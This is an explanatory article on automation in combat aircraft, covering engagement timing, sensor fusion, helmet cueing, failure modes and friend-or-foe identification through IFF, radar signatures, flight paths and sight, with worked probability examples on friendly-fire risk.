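# Automated targeting and control in combat aircraft, and how it fails

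## The steps of an air engagement and the time automation saves

Combat aircraft automate much of the work that pilots once did by eye, by hand and by mental arithmetic. Sensors find other aircraft, computers estimate where those aircraft are heading and whether a weapon can reach them, and missiles steer themselves to the target. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the human factors standard of the United States Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a function that a device performs independently and that a person used to perform. A gunsight that computes how far ahead of a moving target to shoot meets this definition, but a fixed ring sight does not.

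For roughly fifty years, the human eye was the main sensor in air combat and the gun was the main weapon. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a 2015 study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American defence research institute, traces what changed after that, using a database of 1,467 victories credited to pilots between 1965 and 2013. Israeli pilots scored 62 of their 66 claimed victories in the 1967 war with guns. In the Yom Kippur War six years later, missiles accounted for 79 of 164. Pilots overclaim, and CSBA thinks the true number of aircraft shot down is probably less than half the number credited, but the shift from guns to missiles is too large for overclaiming to explain. Most engagements now begin before either pilot can see the other, so crews follow the fight mainly through cockpit displays and information from other aircraft, and it is harder for them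 to catch a wrong symbol on a display by looking outside.

### From first detection to the pull-out

An engagement runs from detecting an aircraft or ground target to firing on it and seeing the result. It has eight steps. The crew detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, decides whether to attack, aims, fires, guides the weapon and recovers, which means getting the aircraft safely out of the attack. The steps overlap, and a crew may have to return to an earlier one, for example if the target turns and the radar loses it.

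A pilot searching by eye has sharp vision only in a cone about 2 degrees wide. For a search sector 90 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, CSBA puts the chance of spotting an approaching fighter in a single look at 1 in 450 at 7 nautical miles, 1 in 110 at 3 miles and about 1 in 5 at 2 miles. CSBA allows for only 20 such looks a minute because the pilot also has to fly, navigate and watch the instruments. Unaided search therefore becomes dependable at about 2 nautical miles. Fighter radars of the mid-1960s could already detect and track a target at 15 miles or more, and a controller on the ground could help before that. The U.S. Navy's *Radar Training Flight Procedures* includes the unknown aircraft's heading, manoeuvres, composition and altitude in the information a controller gives the crew before an intercept. Early detection matters a great deal, since a US Air Force analysis of 112 engagements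 from the Vietnam War concluded that 80 percent of the aircrew who were shot down had not known that an attack was coming.

A track is the aircraft's continuing estimate of where a detected object is and how it moves. Pilots originally kept this estimate in their heads, and the effort of following one opponent soon left them unsure where everyone else was. Gerd Barkhorn, a German pilot credited with 302 victories in the Second World War, thought manoeuvring combat was not worthwhile for similar reasons, and estimated that 80 to 90 percent of his victims never suspected an attack. Radar at first gave pilots different manual work. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), written by four Lockheed Martin employees, recalls that pilots spent "precious minutes" setting up radar scans and adjusting the antenna's tilt, the receiver's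 gain and the refresh rate while watching several displays. In the F-35, the American single-seat stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin makes, software does most of this adjustment.

Combat identification means deciding, from all available evidence, whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Pilots once had to fly close enough to recognise a shape or a marking. Modern aircraft can also send a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers (identification friend or foe, or IFF), and they gather evidence from radar, infrared cameras and radio receivers. People still make the decision to attack, following the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a crew may fire. Software gives them some help with identification. In the F-35, the pilot programs an assistant with identification rules, and it checks each track against them.

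To aim a gun at a hard-turning aircraft, the attacker must fly in the same plane of motion as the target, come within range and point far enough ahead of the target, all at once. A First World War aircraft moved about 5 metres, nearly its own length, while a bullet travelled 100 metres. In the jet combat of Korea and Vietnam, the lead, or distance ahead of the target, could reach 100 metres or more. Fire-control computers, which calculate where and when to shoot, took over estimating the lead. Guided missiles further reduced the need for accurate aim because they correct their own course after launch.

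The pilot still usually fires by pressing the trigger, but a computer now calculates whether the missile can reach the target and shows the pilot the result. Guidance after firing depends on the weapon. Gun shells are unguided. With the AIM-7 Sparrow, a radar-guided missile of the Vietnam era, the launching fighter must keep its radar on the target until impact. A heat-seeking missile such as the AIM-9 Sidewinder follows the target with its own seeker, the sensor in its nose. The newer AIM-120 carries a small radar for the last part of its flight, so the pilot can turn away sooner than with a Sparrow.

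During recovery, pilots have to break off, look for the next attacker and avoid the terrain, often while still focused on the target. This step gets less attention than the others, but it can be fatal. Two of the 66 victories Israel claimed in 1967 were aircraft that flew into the ground while manoeuvring, with no weapon involved. Some aircraft can now pull out of a dive automatically.

### Seventy-two seconds

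Two jets flying head-on at 500 knots each close at 1,000 knots (nautical miles an hour), or just over 500 metres a second. The time until they meet, in seconds, is 3,600 times the distance between them in nautical miles, divided by their closing speed in knots.

| Distance between the aircraft | Time until they meet | What the distance means for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | 72 seconds | Upper limit of the middle stage of an intercept in US Navy training |
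| 15 nautical miles | 54 seconds | Reach of a mid-1960s fighter radar |
| 10 nautical miles | 36 seconds | A pilot can see a fighter in good conditions, if already looking straight at it |
| 5 nautical miles | 18 seconds | Time for about six looks at CSBA's search rate |
| 2 nautical miles | 7 seconds | Unaided visual search becomes likely to succeed |

The training stages come from the U.S. Navy's *Intercept Procedures Textbook*, which divides an intercept by range and assigns a weapon to each part. Beyond 20 miles, the crew turns towards the target and fires a long-range missile if conditions allow. Inside 20 miles, it watches for and reacts to changes in the target's heading, altitude and speed, and uses the Sparrow. Close in, it manoeuvres for a Sidewinder shot. The crew must do all of this, identify the target and decide whether to attack within the times in the table.

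Head-on engagements are the hardest case. A fighter overtaking another from behind with a 100-knot speed advantage takes the same 72 seconds to close just 2 miles. Time pressure therefore varies widely between engagements, and a pilot who approaches an unaware target from the rear may have a full minute to look again.

In a head-on engagement, most of the time saved comes from detecting the opponent farther away. A pilot who first sees the opponent by eye at 2 miles has 7 seconds for all the later steps, while a pilot who detects it by radar at 15 miles has 54. Flipping switches faster could never save those 47 seconds. The extra time is usable, however, only if the later steps can also happen at long range, and for decades identification could not. American F-4 crews in Vietnam carried Sparrow missiles that could in theory hit targets far beyond visual range, but friendly and enemy aircraft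 flew mixed together and crews had to be sure of a target before launching. CSBA counts two confirmed kills beyond visual range in the whole war. Crews who detected an aircraft early spent most of the extra time flying towards it without having identified it.

### What one trigger press contains

A modern fighter compresses many of the steps a pilot takes to fire a Sidewinder missile at close range. A former pilot of the F/A-18 Hornet fighter described the procedure in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a news report on how a Kuwaiti Hornet shot down three American F-15Es.

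The pilot puts the aircraft in its air-to-air mode, then selects the Sidewinder with a switch on the control stick and chooses how the radar scans with another control, also under the pilot's hands. The radar then searches for a target while the missile's seeker searches for a source of heat. In a combat mode, the radar forms a track "almost immediately". The weapon system points the Sidewinder's seeker at the radar track, and if the target is within the missile's physical reach, the word SHOOT appears. The pilot presses the trigger to launch the missile.

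Detection, tracking, range estimation and most of the aiming now happen between the choice of a radar mode and the appearance of a cue. The former pilot does not say how long this takes, and his account is one person's description, not a timed trial. Still, the older sequence clearly demanded more of a gun pilot, who had to work out range, lead and the target's plane of motion continuously while flying the aircraft to its limits.

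This chain does not include identification or the decision to attack. The SHOOT cue depends on whether the missile's speed, range and ability to turn will carry it to the target, so it would also appear for a friendly aircraft. The pilot has to identify the target by other means, either before starting the sequence or while the machine completes its part, and the machine now finishes too quickly to leave much time for thought.

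The pilot can also use a cruder method, pointing the aircraft at the target and firing on the seeker alone. The radar then supplies no information, and the former pilot warned that the missile may not reach the target. In the normal sequence, the pilot uses the radar mainly to confirm that the shot is possible.

### Sensor fusion

At longer range, pilots spend the time assembling a picture from many incomplete reports. Radar measures distance well. An infrared camera gives a good direction but normally no distance. A radio receiver may recognise the type of an enemy's radar without locating it precisely, and a wingman's aircraft may detect something that the pilot's own sensors miss. Sensor fusion combines these reports into one track and one label per object.

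The F-35's inputs are its radar, receivers that pick up other radars' transmissions, a targeting camera, six infrared cameras that together cover every direction around the aircraft, the IFF equipment and two datalinks. Lemons and colleagues describe the processing as a loop. When a report arrives, the software first determines whether it belongs to an existing track or a new object (data association). It then updates the object's estimated position and velocity and the measure of their accuracy. A parallel calculation updates the estimates of whose side the object is on, its class and its type, each with a level of confidence. About once a second, the software ranks all tracks, checks whether each is accurate and complete enough, and requests new measurements for those that fall short. A scheduler picks the sensor mode that can best supply each measurement while keeping some capacity free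 to search for new objects, and the result goes back into the loop.

SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* gives an example, from a Lockheed engineer named Skaff, of sensors working together without any action by the pilot. When the infrared cameras find an object within the radar's field, the software points the radar in that direction to measure the distance. If the object later leaves the radar's field, the cameras keep tracking it until another sensor can pick it up.

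In a simplified case, two sensors measure the same position with independent errors of typical size *a* and *b*. The best combination of their measurements gives more weight to the more accurate sensor and has an error *c* given by 1/*c*² = 1/*a*² + 1/*b*². Errors of 100 metres and 50 metres combine to about 45 metres. This works only if both measurements come from the same aircraft. If the association step has joined reports of two different aircraft, the combined position lies between them, where there is no aircraft, but the formula still gives the smaller error. A fusion system therefore needs separate checks to detect wrongly joined reports.

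The opposite mistake splits one aircraft into two tracks. Lemons and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to ensure that tracks were real and not duplicates, and that the volume of data F-35s exchange made it harder. They say the last few software versions of the development phase were meant to reduce the resulting clutter. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by the American watchdog Project On Government Oversight, also reported that test pilots saw double because of false tracks. Both accounts concern software from the aircraft's development, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in later versions. A crew may suspect a duplicate because its two symbols fly in step, but the display gives no sign of the error when one symbol stands for two aircraft.

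### Cueing through the helmet

After seeing a track on a screen, the pilot must still find the real aircraft in the sky. Helmet-mounted cueing shows the pilot where to look. A tracker measures where the pilot's head is pointing, the computer compares that direction with the direction of the track, and the helmet's visor shows a symbol over the spot where the target should be, or an arrow towards it. The pilot can also point a sensor or a missile's seeker at an object by looking at it, without turning the aircraft. The F-35's helmet display covers a field 40 degrees by 30 and tracks the head by magnetic, inertial and optical means at once. It replaces the glass head-up display mounted above the instrument panel in earlier fighters.

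A pilot who searches a whole sector with a 2-degree cone of sharp vision will probably miss a fighter at 5 miles, but a pilot with an accurate cue showing where to look has a fair chance of seeing it. *Hmd Cueing Mode Degradation*, a technical paper on helmet-mounted displays, warns that errors in aligning the display with the outside world enlarge the area the pilot must search and can cut the range of visual acquisition by a factor of three. In the head-on case, a pilot who would see the other aircraft at 6 miles with a well-aligned cue, with 22 seconds to go, would then see it only at 2 miles, with 7 seconds left. The misaligned symbol looks as crisp as an accurate one, so the pilot may conclude that the target is hard to see.

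*Combined 3-D auditory-visual cueing for a visual target acquisition task* (Westergren, Havig and Heft, 2007) notes that earlier studies found that helmet displays let pilots spend more time looking away from the aircraft's nose, but that anything displayed can block part of the view. In the F-35's development tests, according to POGO, pilots trying to fire a late-model Sidewinder at test targets found that the symbols on their visors hid the target and would not hold steady during tracking.

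### What simulator pilots gained

There are fewer measurements of how much time such aids save than claims about it. One of the more informative experiments, reported in *Integrated Mission/Precision Attack Cockpit Technology (IMPACT)* (Boucek, Orr and colleagues, 1996), tested for the US Air Force whether new displays could let one pilot do the work of the two-person crew in an F-15E strike fighter. Eighteen pilots flew a simulated night attack on a Scud missile launcher in two cockpits. The baseline cockpit was modelled on the F-15E's, and the experimental one added a helmet display, a map display 10 inches square and warning sounds that seemed to come from the direction of the threat.

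Along the route, enemy fighters or missile sites locked on to the aircraft, and the pilot had to find each one visually. Boucek and colleagues measured the time from the warning until the pilot released chaff, the metallised strips that give enemy radar a false echo. Threats the pilot had not found disappeared after 20 seconds. The average time fell from 12.95 seconds in the baseline cockpit to 8.43 in the experimental one, and pilots found roughly 20 percent more of the threats. A workload score that combines time pressure, mental effort and stress fell from 50.78 to 33.20. Pilots also held their course better while searching, since they no longer had to turn the aircraft to put the threat directly to one side and then search up and down for it.

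At a closing speed of 1,000 knots, four and a half seconds correspond to about one and a quarter nautical miles. This gain is useful but far smaller than the one from early radar detection. The comparison also favours any aid that does the work of a missing crew member, because a single pilot flew the baseline cockpit, which the Air Force had designed for two people. Every threat in the search had already locked on to the aircraft, so the pilots knew it was hostile and their times do not include deciding whether it was friend or foe. The experiment tested the three aids together, so only the pilots' ratings separate their effects. The pilots credited the helmet most for direction and height, and the map for direction and distance.

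The aids made no measurable difference during the attack itself. Boucek and colleagues had expected the helmet's wider view to improve weapon delivery, but neither workload nor flying accuracy differed between the cockpits in that phase. They also saw large deviations in altitude and speed with the experimental cockpit at medium altitude. The difference was not statistically significant, but it concerned them because pilots who follow symbols on a visor may look at their instruments less often.

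Another weakness of workload scores is that they depend on pilots' reports of their own effort. In *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen point to practical difficulties in measuring both workload and situation awareness (a pilot's grasp of what is happening around the aircraft). They add that the usual methods assess individuals, even though pilots fly in teams.

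Manufacturers' statements are weaker evidence than the simulator results. Tony Wilson, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, said in The National Interest's *Sensor Fusion* that fusion reduces workload and leaves pilots with spare capacity, which makes them harder to shoot down and more lethal. The claim is plausible and agrees with the direction of the simulator results, but he gave no measurement. Walsh's *Lockheed Martin Tests AI Combat ID On F-35* describes a flight test of a newer product, in which a machine-learning model sorted out ambiguous radio signals and put its own identification on the pilot's display. Lockheed presented the system as a way to reduce workload, but the report contains no times, error rates or workload scores. Lemons and colleagues cite a ratio of 20 simulated kills to each loss in a 2017 exercise, but that result also reflects stealth, tactics and training, so it doesn't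 show how much time fusion saved.

In February 2024, the joint test team halted independent testing of one version of the F-35's software because it was unstable, lacked capabilities and had other deficiencies, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In its later assessment, which used figures up to September 2025, DOT&E still doubted that the team could adequately test the next package of upgrades, because too few test aircraft had the right hardware and recording instruments.

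### The work that automation adds

This automation also gives the pilot new tasks. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), whose model of automation engineers still use widely, stress that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination. In the Hornet sequence, the pilot must know which mode the aircraft is in, because the same hand movement can have different effects in different modes. A radar that forms a track almost at once may have tracked the wrong aircraft, so the pilot has to check which aircraft the symbol covers. With sensor fusion, instead of adjusting the radar, the pilot has to judge whether two symbols are two aircraft, how old a wingman's report is and what evidence supports a label. These checks are mental and leave little trace, so a calculation of time saved can easily omit them, and a pilot with 18 seconds left is likely to drop them first.

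Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. In the F-35, gathering is highly automatic, since the software directs the sensors without the pilot's input. Analysis is largely automatic too, and the experimental identification model extends that automation. The pilot still decides whether to attack and presses the trigger, but a missile may then steer itself all the way to the target. Errors in the automatic stages carry over into the pilot's decision, so a pilot who decides carefully about a track with the wrong label will still decide wrongly.

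Automated systems also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. PetroWiki, an engineering encyclopaedia for the oil industry, reproduces a revised version of a widely used automation scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At the fifth of its eight levels, usually known as a human in the loop, a computer chooses an action and performs it if a human approves. At the sixth, usually known as a human on the loop, it performs the action unless a human disapproves. If the pilot is busy, confused or too late to respond, a system at the fifth level does not fire and may miss a chance to defend the aircraft, while one at the sixth fires and may carry out an attack the pilot would have stopped with more time.

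The labels apply to individual functions, not whole aircraft. A Hornet pilot is in the loop for firing, because the missile does not launch until the pilot pulls the trigger, but has much less control over how the radar forms its track. A person who pulls the trigger within a second or two of a SHOOT cue still counts as a human in the loop, even if they had no time to check anything.

### Four ways to fail

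When an automatic feature contributes to a bad outcome, the cause is usually one of four kinds, and each kind needs a different remedy.

A fault is a failure in which a part breaks or gives false information. If a friendly aircraft's IFF transponder stops working, it doesn't answer the coded question, so the aircraft looks like an enemy to whoever sent the question. CSBA found that the IFF sets of the 1960s were unreliable enough to make American crews extremely reluctant to fire at aircraft they could not see. Better maintenance and built-in tests help against such faults.

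In a deception, an opponent causes the failure with decoys, jamming or disguise. The chaff that ended each search in the IMPACT experiment is an example from the defender's side. The enemy's radar works properly, and a test would find no fault in it, but the real echo it measures comes from a cloud of metal strips.

Wrong input means that the feature correctly carries out a mistaken human choice or entry. In 1994, two American F-15s mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. TWZ recalls that a visual identification did not prevent the mistake. The missiles hit the aircraft the pilots had fired at, so more accurate weapons would not have prevented the deaths.

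A design-limit failure occurs when a feature works as built but is used in conditions it was not built for. Engineers developed the early Sparrow and Sidewinder missiles to hit large bombers that flew high and straight. Over North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, crews fired them at small fighters that turned hard at fairly low altitude. Prewar tests had suggested success rates of 71 percent for the Sparrow and 65 percent for the Sidewinder, but in combat the Sparrow achieved 8 percent and the Sidewinder 15 percent. Some of that gap came from faults in seekers, electronics and the missiles themselves, and the combat totals do not separate these faults from design limits. Crews could not tell the two causes apart when they fired, because in either case the missile left the aircraft normally and then missed.

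## Telling friend from enemy with transponders, radar and eyesight

A radar can detect an aircraft at 15 miles without revealing whose it is. Pilots find out through a series of checks, usually starting with the fastest. They send a coded radio question (IFF), look for features in the radar echo that indicate the aircraft's type, and compare its flight path with what they and their controllers know about the traffic. If doubt remains, they fly close enough to look. A former US Air Force fighter pilot, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, said pilots send the coded question first, then identify the aircraft visually if they get no friendly reply.

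*Non-Cooperative Air Target Identification Using Radar* (1998), from NATO's Research and Technology Organisation (RTO), divides the technical methods into two classes. Cooperative methods, such as IFF, need working equipment on the other aircraft, while non-cooperative methods use whatever that aircraft reflects or emits. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of *Who Goes There* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress on friendly fire, explains that cooperative methods can identify only friends. Positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile therefore has to come from other sources.

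### The coded question

An interrogator sends the IFF question. It shares a secret key with friendly transponders, and the key changes regularly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes the exchange in Mode 4, the encrypted part of the Mark XII system that US forces introduced in the 1960s:

1. The radar detects an aircraft, and the interrogator sends a query in the same direction at 1.03 gigahertz. Four pulses set the timing and up to 32 more carry an encrypted message.
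2. The other aircraft's transponder checks the message against its key. If the message is invalid, the transponder ignores it.
3. If the message is valid, the transponder sends back three pulses at 1.09 gigahertz, after one of 16 possible delays.
4. The interrogator matches the reply to the radar target, and the display marks the target as friendly.

The equipment in an F/A-18 or F-15E queries a target automatically when the radar detects it, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

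Encryption is meant to stop an enemy from sending valid queries or replies. A valid query would make friendly transponders transmit and reveal their positions, and a valid reply would let the enemy pass as a friend. Mode 4 made sending either difficult but not impossible. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an enemy might record a real query and rebroadcast it, or send scores of guesses a second until one worked.

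The older military modes have no such protection. In Mode 3, which airliners use under the name Mode A, the transponder replies with one of 4,096 numbers. The reply helps a controller follow a particular flight, but anyone with a transponder can send it.

A reply does not contain the sender's position, so the interrogator has to work out which aircraft it came from. The time the reply takes gives the distance. Direction is harder, because a small antenna spreads its beam widely at IFF frequencies. Figures from the Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, imply a beam about 35 degrees wide for an antenna half a metre long. At 10 nautical miles, that beam is about 6 miles across. If a friend and an enemy are both inside it at nearly the same distance, the system may attach the friend's reply to the enemy's symbol, so that the crew sees the usual friendly mark on a hostile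 aircraft.

### What silence shows

A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that gives no valid reply may be an enemy, but it may also be an airliner, a neutral aircraft, an ally without compatible equipment or a friend whose equipment is not working. In 1993, few US allies had Mark XII.

Pilots sometimes deliberately keep a friendly aircraft from answering IFF queries. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they switched off their IFF on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that a query, even from their own side, would make the transponder transmit and give them away. Mistakes can also prevent an answer. Mode 4 keys came in printed form and someone had to set them in the transponder mechanically, so an aircraft could take off with the wrong one.

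| Why a friend is silent | What the crew asking sees | What the silent crew can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder switched off | No reply in any mode | The position of the switch, if someone checks it |
| Wrong key | No Mode 4 reply, though Mode 3 may still work | Probably nothing, since the transponder ignores queries that don't match its key |
| Power or equipment fault | No reply, or none in Mode 4 | A warning if the equipment detects the fault, otherwise nothing |
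| Antenna blocked by the aircraft's own wing or body | Replies that come and go as the aircraft turns | Nothing |
| Fault or wrong key in the interrogator | No Mode 4 reply from any aircraft | Nothing, because no valid query reaches it |
| Jamming, or replies that overlap | Missing or garbled replies, often from several aircraft | Often nothing |

In all six cases, the pilot who sent the query at first sees a track without a friendly mark. Telling the cases apart takes time. Pilots can rule out a fault in their own interrogator by querying an aircraft they already know is friendly, such as a wingman. To rule out a blocked antenna, they have to keep querying the other aircraft while it turns. When two aircraft are 10 miles apart and 36 seconds from meeting head-on, a crew may have time for one of these tests.

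The crew of an aircraft that doesn't answer an identification signal usually can't help, because they don't know the signal was sent. The crew of a British Tornado shot down by an American Patriot missile in 2003 did not know beforehand that their Mode 4 identification equipment had a fault, according to Gadsden and Outteridge (2006).

### Reading the radar echo

Some evidence is available whether or not the other aircraft cooperates. The best-known kind is jet engine modulation, a pattern that an engine's spinning front blades leave in the radar echo. Radar waves enter the air intake and bounce off the moving blades, which shift the frequency of the echo slightly. The shift repeats as each blade passes.

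A fan with 30 blades turning 200 times a second produces a pattern that repeats 6,000 times a second. A fan with 40 blades turning 150 times a second produces the same rate, so the radar has to find the rotation rate separately before it can count the blades. Slight differences between blades help because they leave a weaker pattern that repeats once per turn. The blade count is more useful than the frequency because it stays the same when the pilot moves the throttle.

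*(A) study on the aircraft target classification and localization with ground radar*, a Korean dissertation, uses such patterns to identify the engine and, from the engine, the aircraft. The second step is weaker because the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine, while American F-16s use engines from two manufacturers. The method should at least separate fighters from transports, because transports have much larger and slower fans. It also needs the right viewing angle, and in a turning fight the radar may stop detecting the blades just when the pilot needs to identify the other aircraft.

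A high-resolution radar is meant to identify an aircraft by its structure. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is 300 metres long, so a whole fighter appears as one blob. A 5-nanosecond pulse can separate parts of the aircraft whose distances from the radar differ by about 75 centimetres. The radar then compares the pattern of strong and weak reflections with a catalogue. An aircraft's pattern from the side looks nothing like its pattern from the front, so the catalogue must cover every possible enemy from every angle. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected that enemies who learned which features the software relied on would alter them. That risk would keep a country from sharing the software freely with all its allies.

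Receivers can also recognise another aircraft's radar from its frequency, the shape of its pulses and how often it repeats them. This works at long range without revealing the receiving aircraft, but only if the other aircraft is using its radar.

All these methods identify equipment, which is a poor guide to allegiance when both sides buy from the same suppliers. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq flew the same kind of French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting on the American side. In 1998, NATO RTO still called rapid and reliable identification at long range a challenging problem. Newer systems use machine learning to find distinguishing patterns, but they still have to infer an aircraft's allegiance from its type.

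### Flight path and the controller's report

When an aircraft's radar echo doesn't show whether it is friend or enemy, how it flies and where it came from can. If an airborne radar aircraft such as the American AWACS sees a fighter take off from an enemy airfield and tracks it continuously, few people would doubt that it is hostile. But this evidence depends on an unbroken track. The radar may merge two aircraft that fly close together, or lose one that passes behind a mountain. Afterward, the controller can no longer be sure which aircraft came from the enemy airfield.

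Air forces also use planned flight paths to tell friend from enemy. Commanders can set aside a strip of airspace for ground-based missiles and keep friendly aircraft out of it, except in agreed corridors. Missile crews may then treat any aircraft in the strip but outside those corridors as hostile. The rule saves time, but crews may mistake a friendly aircraft that strays off course for an enemy. It also works only if everyone has the current plan. In the Gulf War, the US Navy and Air Force had trouble passing each other their daily flying orders, partly because their radios were not always compatible.

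If one member of a formation turns out to be hostile, pilots assume that the rest are too. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this informal rule was usually right, but pointed out that it fails when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy. It also found that, in training exercises, air defence crews who had just come under simulated attack were much more likely to call the next aircraft hostile.

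A controller can correct mistakes like these with information the pilot lacks, such as which friendly flights are in the area. But the controller's report takes time to arrive, and in a large battle it may be late because the data networks are full.

### Looking

The Aviationist describes visual identification as standard procedure across Western air forces when other means can't establish an aircraft's identity. It seems the most trustworthy check because the pilot sees the aircraft itself, and its main limit is distance. A fighter with a 13-metre wingspan covers an angle of about 5 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) at 5 nautical miles, and a person with normal eyesight can make out details of about 1 arcminute. From the front, the aircraft is about five visible details wide, and its fuselage perhaps one. At 2 nautical miles it is about 12 details wide, which may be enough to recognise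 its shape, but two aircraft flying head-on would then meet in only 7 seconds.

Many aircraft also look alike. From directly ahead or behind, the Soviet-designed Su-27 resembles the American F-14, although it is thinner. Its nose and canopy can also pass for those of an F-16 if the observer does not know how far away it is. Equipment hung under the wings changes an aircraft's outline too. Fuel tanks made the two Black Hawk helicopters shot down in 1994 look more like Iraqi Hinds, which is what F-15 pilots mistook them for (Newdick, 2026, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*).

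A pilot who flies close enough to recognise an enemy aircraft by sight is also within range of its weapons and has given up the advantage of a long-range missile. Approaching from behind allows more time to identify it, but the pilot first has to get there unseen.

### How many silent aircraft are friends

Whether an aircraft's failure to reply to IFF justifies suspicion depends heavily on how many of the aircraft in the area are friendly. Suppose that 100 aircraft are flying, 95 friendly and 5 hostile, and that 98 percent of the friendly ones and none of the hostile ones reply correctly. These round numbers are only illustrative.

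On average, 2 percent of the 95 friends, or 1.9 aircraft, are silent, along with all 5 enemies, so 28 percent of the silent aircraft are friendly. A pilot who fired at every silent aircraft would hit a friend more than one time in four, even though the IFF equipment works 98 percent of the time. If 50 of the 100 aircraft were hostile, the same equipment would leave only 1 friend silent along with 50 enemies, and the friendly share would fall to 2 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly noted that when the United States controls the air in a war, most unidentified aircraft are likely to be friendly, so a missing reply will probably not justify firing.

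A second check, such as a radar method, might flag 95 percent of hostile aircraft and mistakenly flag 5 percent of friends. Used alone, it would be worse than IFF. It would flag 4.75 enemies and 4.75 friends, so half the flagged aircraft would be friendly. Used only on the silent aircraft, it would flag 4.75 of the 5 enemies and 5 percent of the 1.9 friends, or 0.095. Friends would then make up about 2 percent of the flagged aircraft.

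This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that a friend whose IFF has failed is no more likely than any other friend to fail the second check. If a single cause makes both checks fail, the 5 percent error rate no longer applies to friends whose IFF has failed.

| Aircraft that meet the condition | Friendly | Hostile | Friendly share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 1.9 | 5 | 28% |
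| No reply, and flagged by an independent check | 0.095 | 4.75 | 2% |
| The same, but one cause defeats both checks for half the silent friends | 1.0 | 4.75 | 17% |
| The same, but one cause defeats both checks for all the silent friends | 1.9 | 4.75 | 29% |

In the last row, the second check removes a few enemies but no friends, so friends make up a slightly larger share of those left than with IFF alone.

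A single fault can make a friendly aircraft fail several identification checks at once. An electrical failure can disable both the transponder and the datalink that reports the aircraft's position to its own side. A damaged aircraft may lose its radio and also stray from its planned route, which makes its flight path look suspicious. The controller's report may not be independent evidence either. AWACS and ground radars query the same transponders as fighters do, so a controller who says that an aircraft is unidentified may only be repeating that it did not reply. The pilot can't tell that the controller's report is based on the same missing reply.

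When two checks make the same mistake, their agreement can make a launch more likely. In 2003, two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy Hornet for an Iraqi missile. According to Newdick, the matching reports made the operators and their command centre increasingly confident, and the centre ordered the launch that killed the pilot.

### Rules that require more than silence

According to the Defense Science Board, the rules of engagement in the 1991 Gulf War required three things before an American fighter could fire: no IFF reply, a positive indication that the target was hostile, and confirmation from a source outside the aircraft, such as AWACS. A missing reply counted only as a sign that the target was not friendly, so evidence that it was an enemy had to come from something else, such as the signals of a hostile radar.

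No coalition aircraft fell to friendly fire in that war, but the rules were only part of the reason. Iraq flew few aircraft, which made identification easier, and commanders kept ground-based missiles from firing at aircraft. Exercises in the early 1990s suggest what might have happened otherwise. When missile batteries and fighters shared the same airspace, losses to friendly fire exceeded 30 percent in some trials. The Defense Science Board did not treat that figure as a forecast, because the participants had hardly practised the procedure.

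The rules also kept Navy and Marine F/A-18s out of the fight because the aircraft lacked the equipment to comply. The Pentagon later planned to spend $216 million fitting IFF interrogators to 450 of them, or about $480,000 each.

Extra checks take time, and at a closing speed of 1,000 knots, two aircraft get 2.8 nautical miles closer during a 10-second check. A rule that requires visual identification adds a much longer delay, which uses up most of the time gained by early radar detection.

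Extra checks also let some enemies escape. In the worked example, the second check misses 5 percent of hostile aircraft. A third check of the same quality would cut the friendly share from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, but the second and third checks together would miss nearly 10 percent of enemies. Critics claimed after the Gulf War that over-strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape, and that it later shot down a US Navy jet. The Defense Department was uncertain at the time but believed a missile fired from the ground was responsible.

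How much certainty to require before firing depends on which mistake is worse. If shooting down a friend is *k* times as bad as letting an enemy go, firing does less harm on average than holding fire only when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 10, the threshold is 91 percent. In the example, silence alone makes an aircraft 72 percent likely to be hostile, which is below the threshold, while silence plus an independent check makes it 98 percent likely. If letting an enemy go is ten times as bad as shooting down a friend, the threshold falls to 9 percent and silence alone is enough.

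The Office of Technology Assessment found both attitudes in practice. During hostilities, pilots defending an aircraft carrier assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless proven friendly or harmless, because a single attacker could disable the ship. Pilots defending a wide area assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, because defences behind them would have another chance to engage it. A pilot who feels in immediate danger tends to shift towards assuming that an unknown aircraft is hostile, regardless of orders.

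No rules on when crews may fire can eliminate both friendly fire and losses to the enemy. The Defense Science Board argued that the rules that minimise friendly fire usually do not minimise total casualties, because a force that hardly ever fires loses more people to the enemy. Better identification eases this trade-off because commanders can let crews fire sooner without hitting more friendly forces.

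### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

Reducing the number of silent friendly aircraft would improve identification. In the worked example, halving their number from 1.9 to 0.95 would reduce the friendly share of silent aircraft from 28 to 16 percent. Unlike an extra check, this would not let any enemies go.

FlightGlobal lists limited range, replies that interfere with each other and doubts about the encryption among Mode 4's problems. Military users told the Office of Technology Assessment that it was easy to jam. The Defense Science Board heard conflicting accounts of how well Mode 4 worked in the field, so it called for a thorough evaluation.

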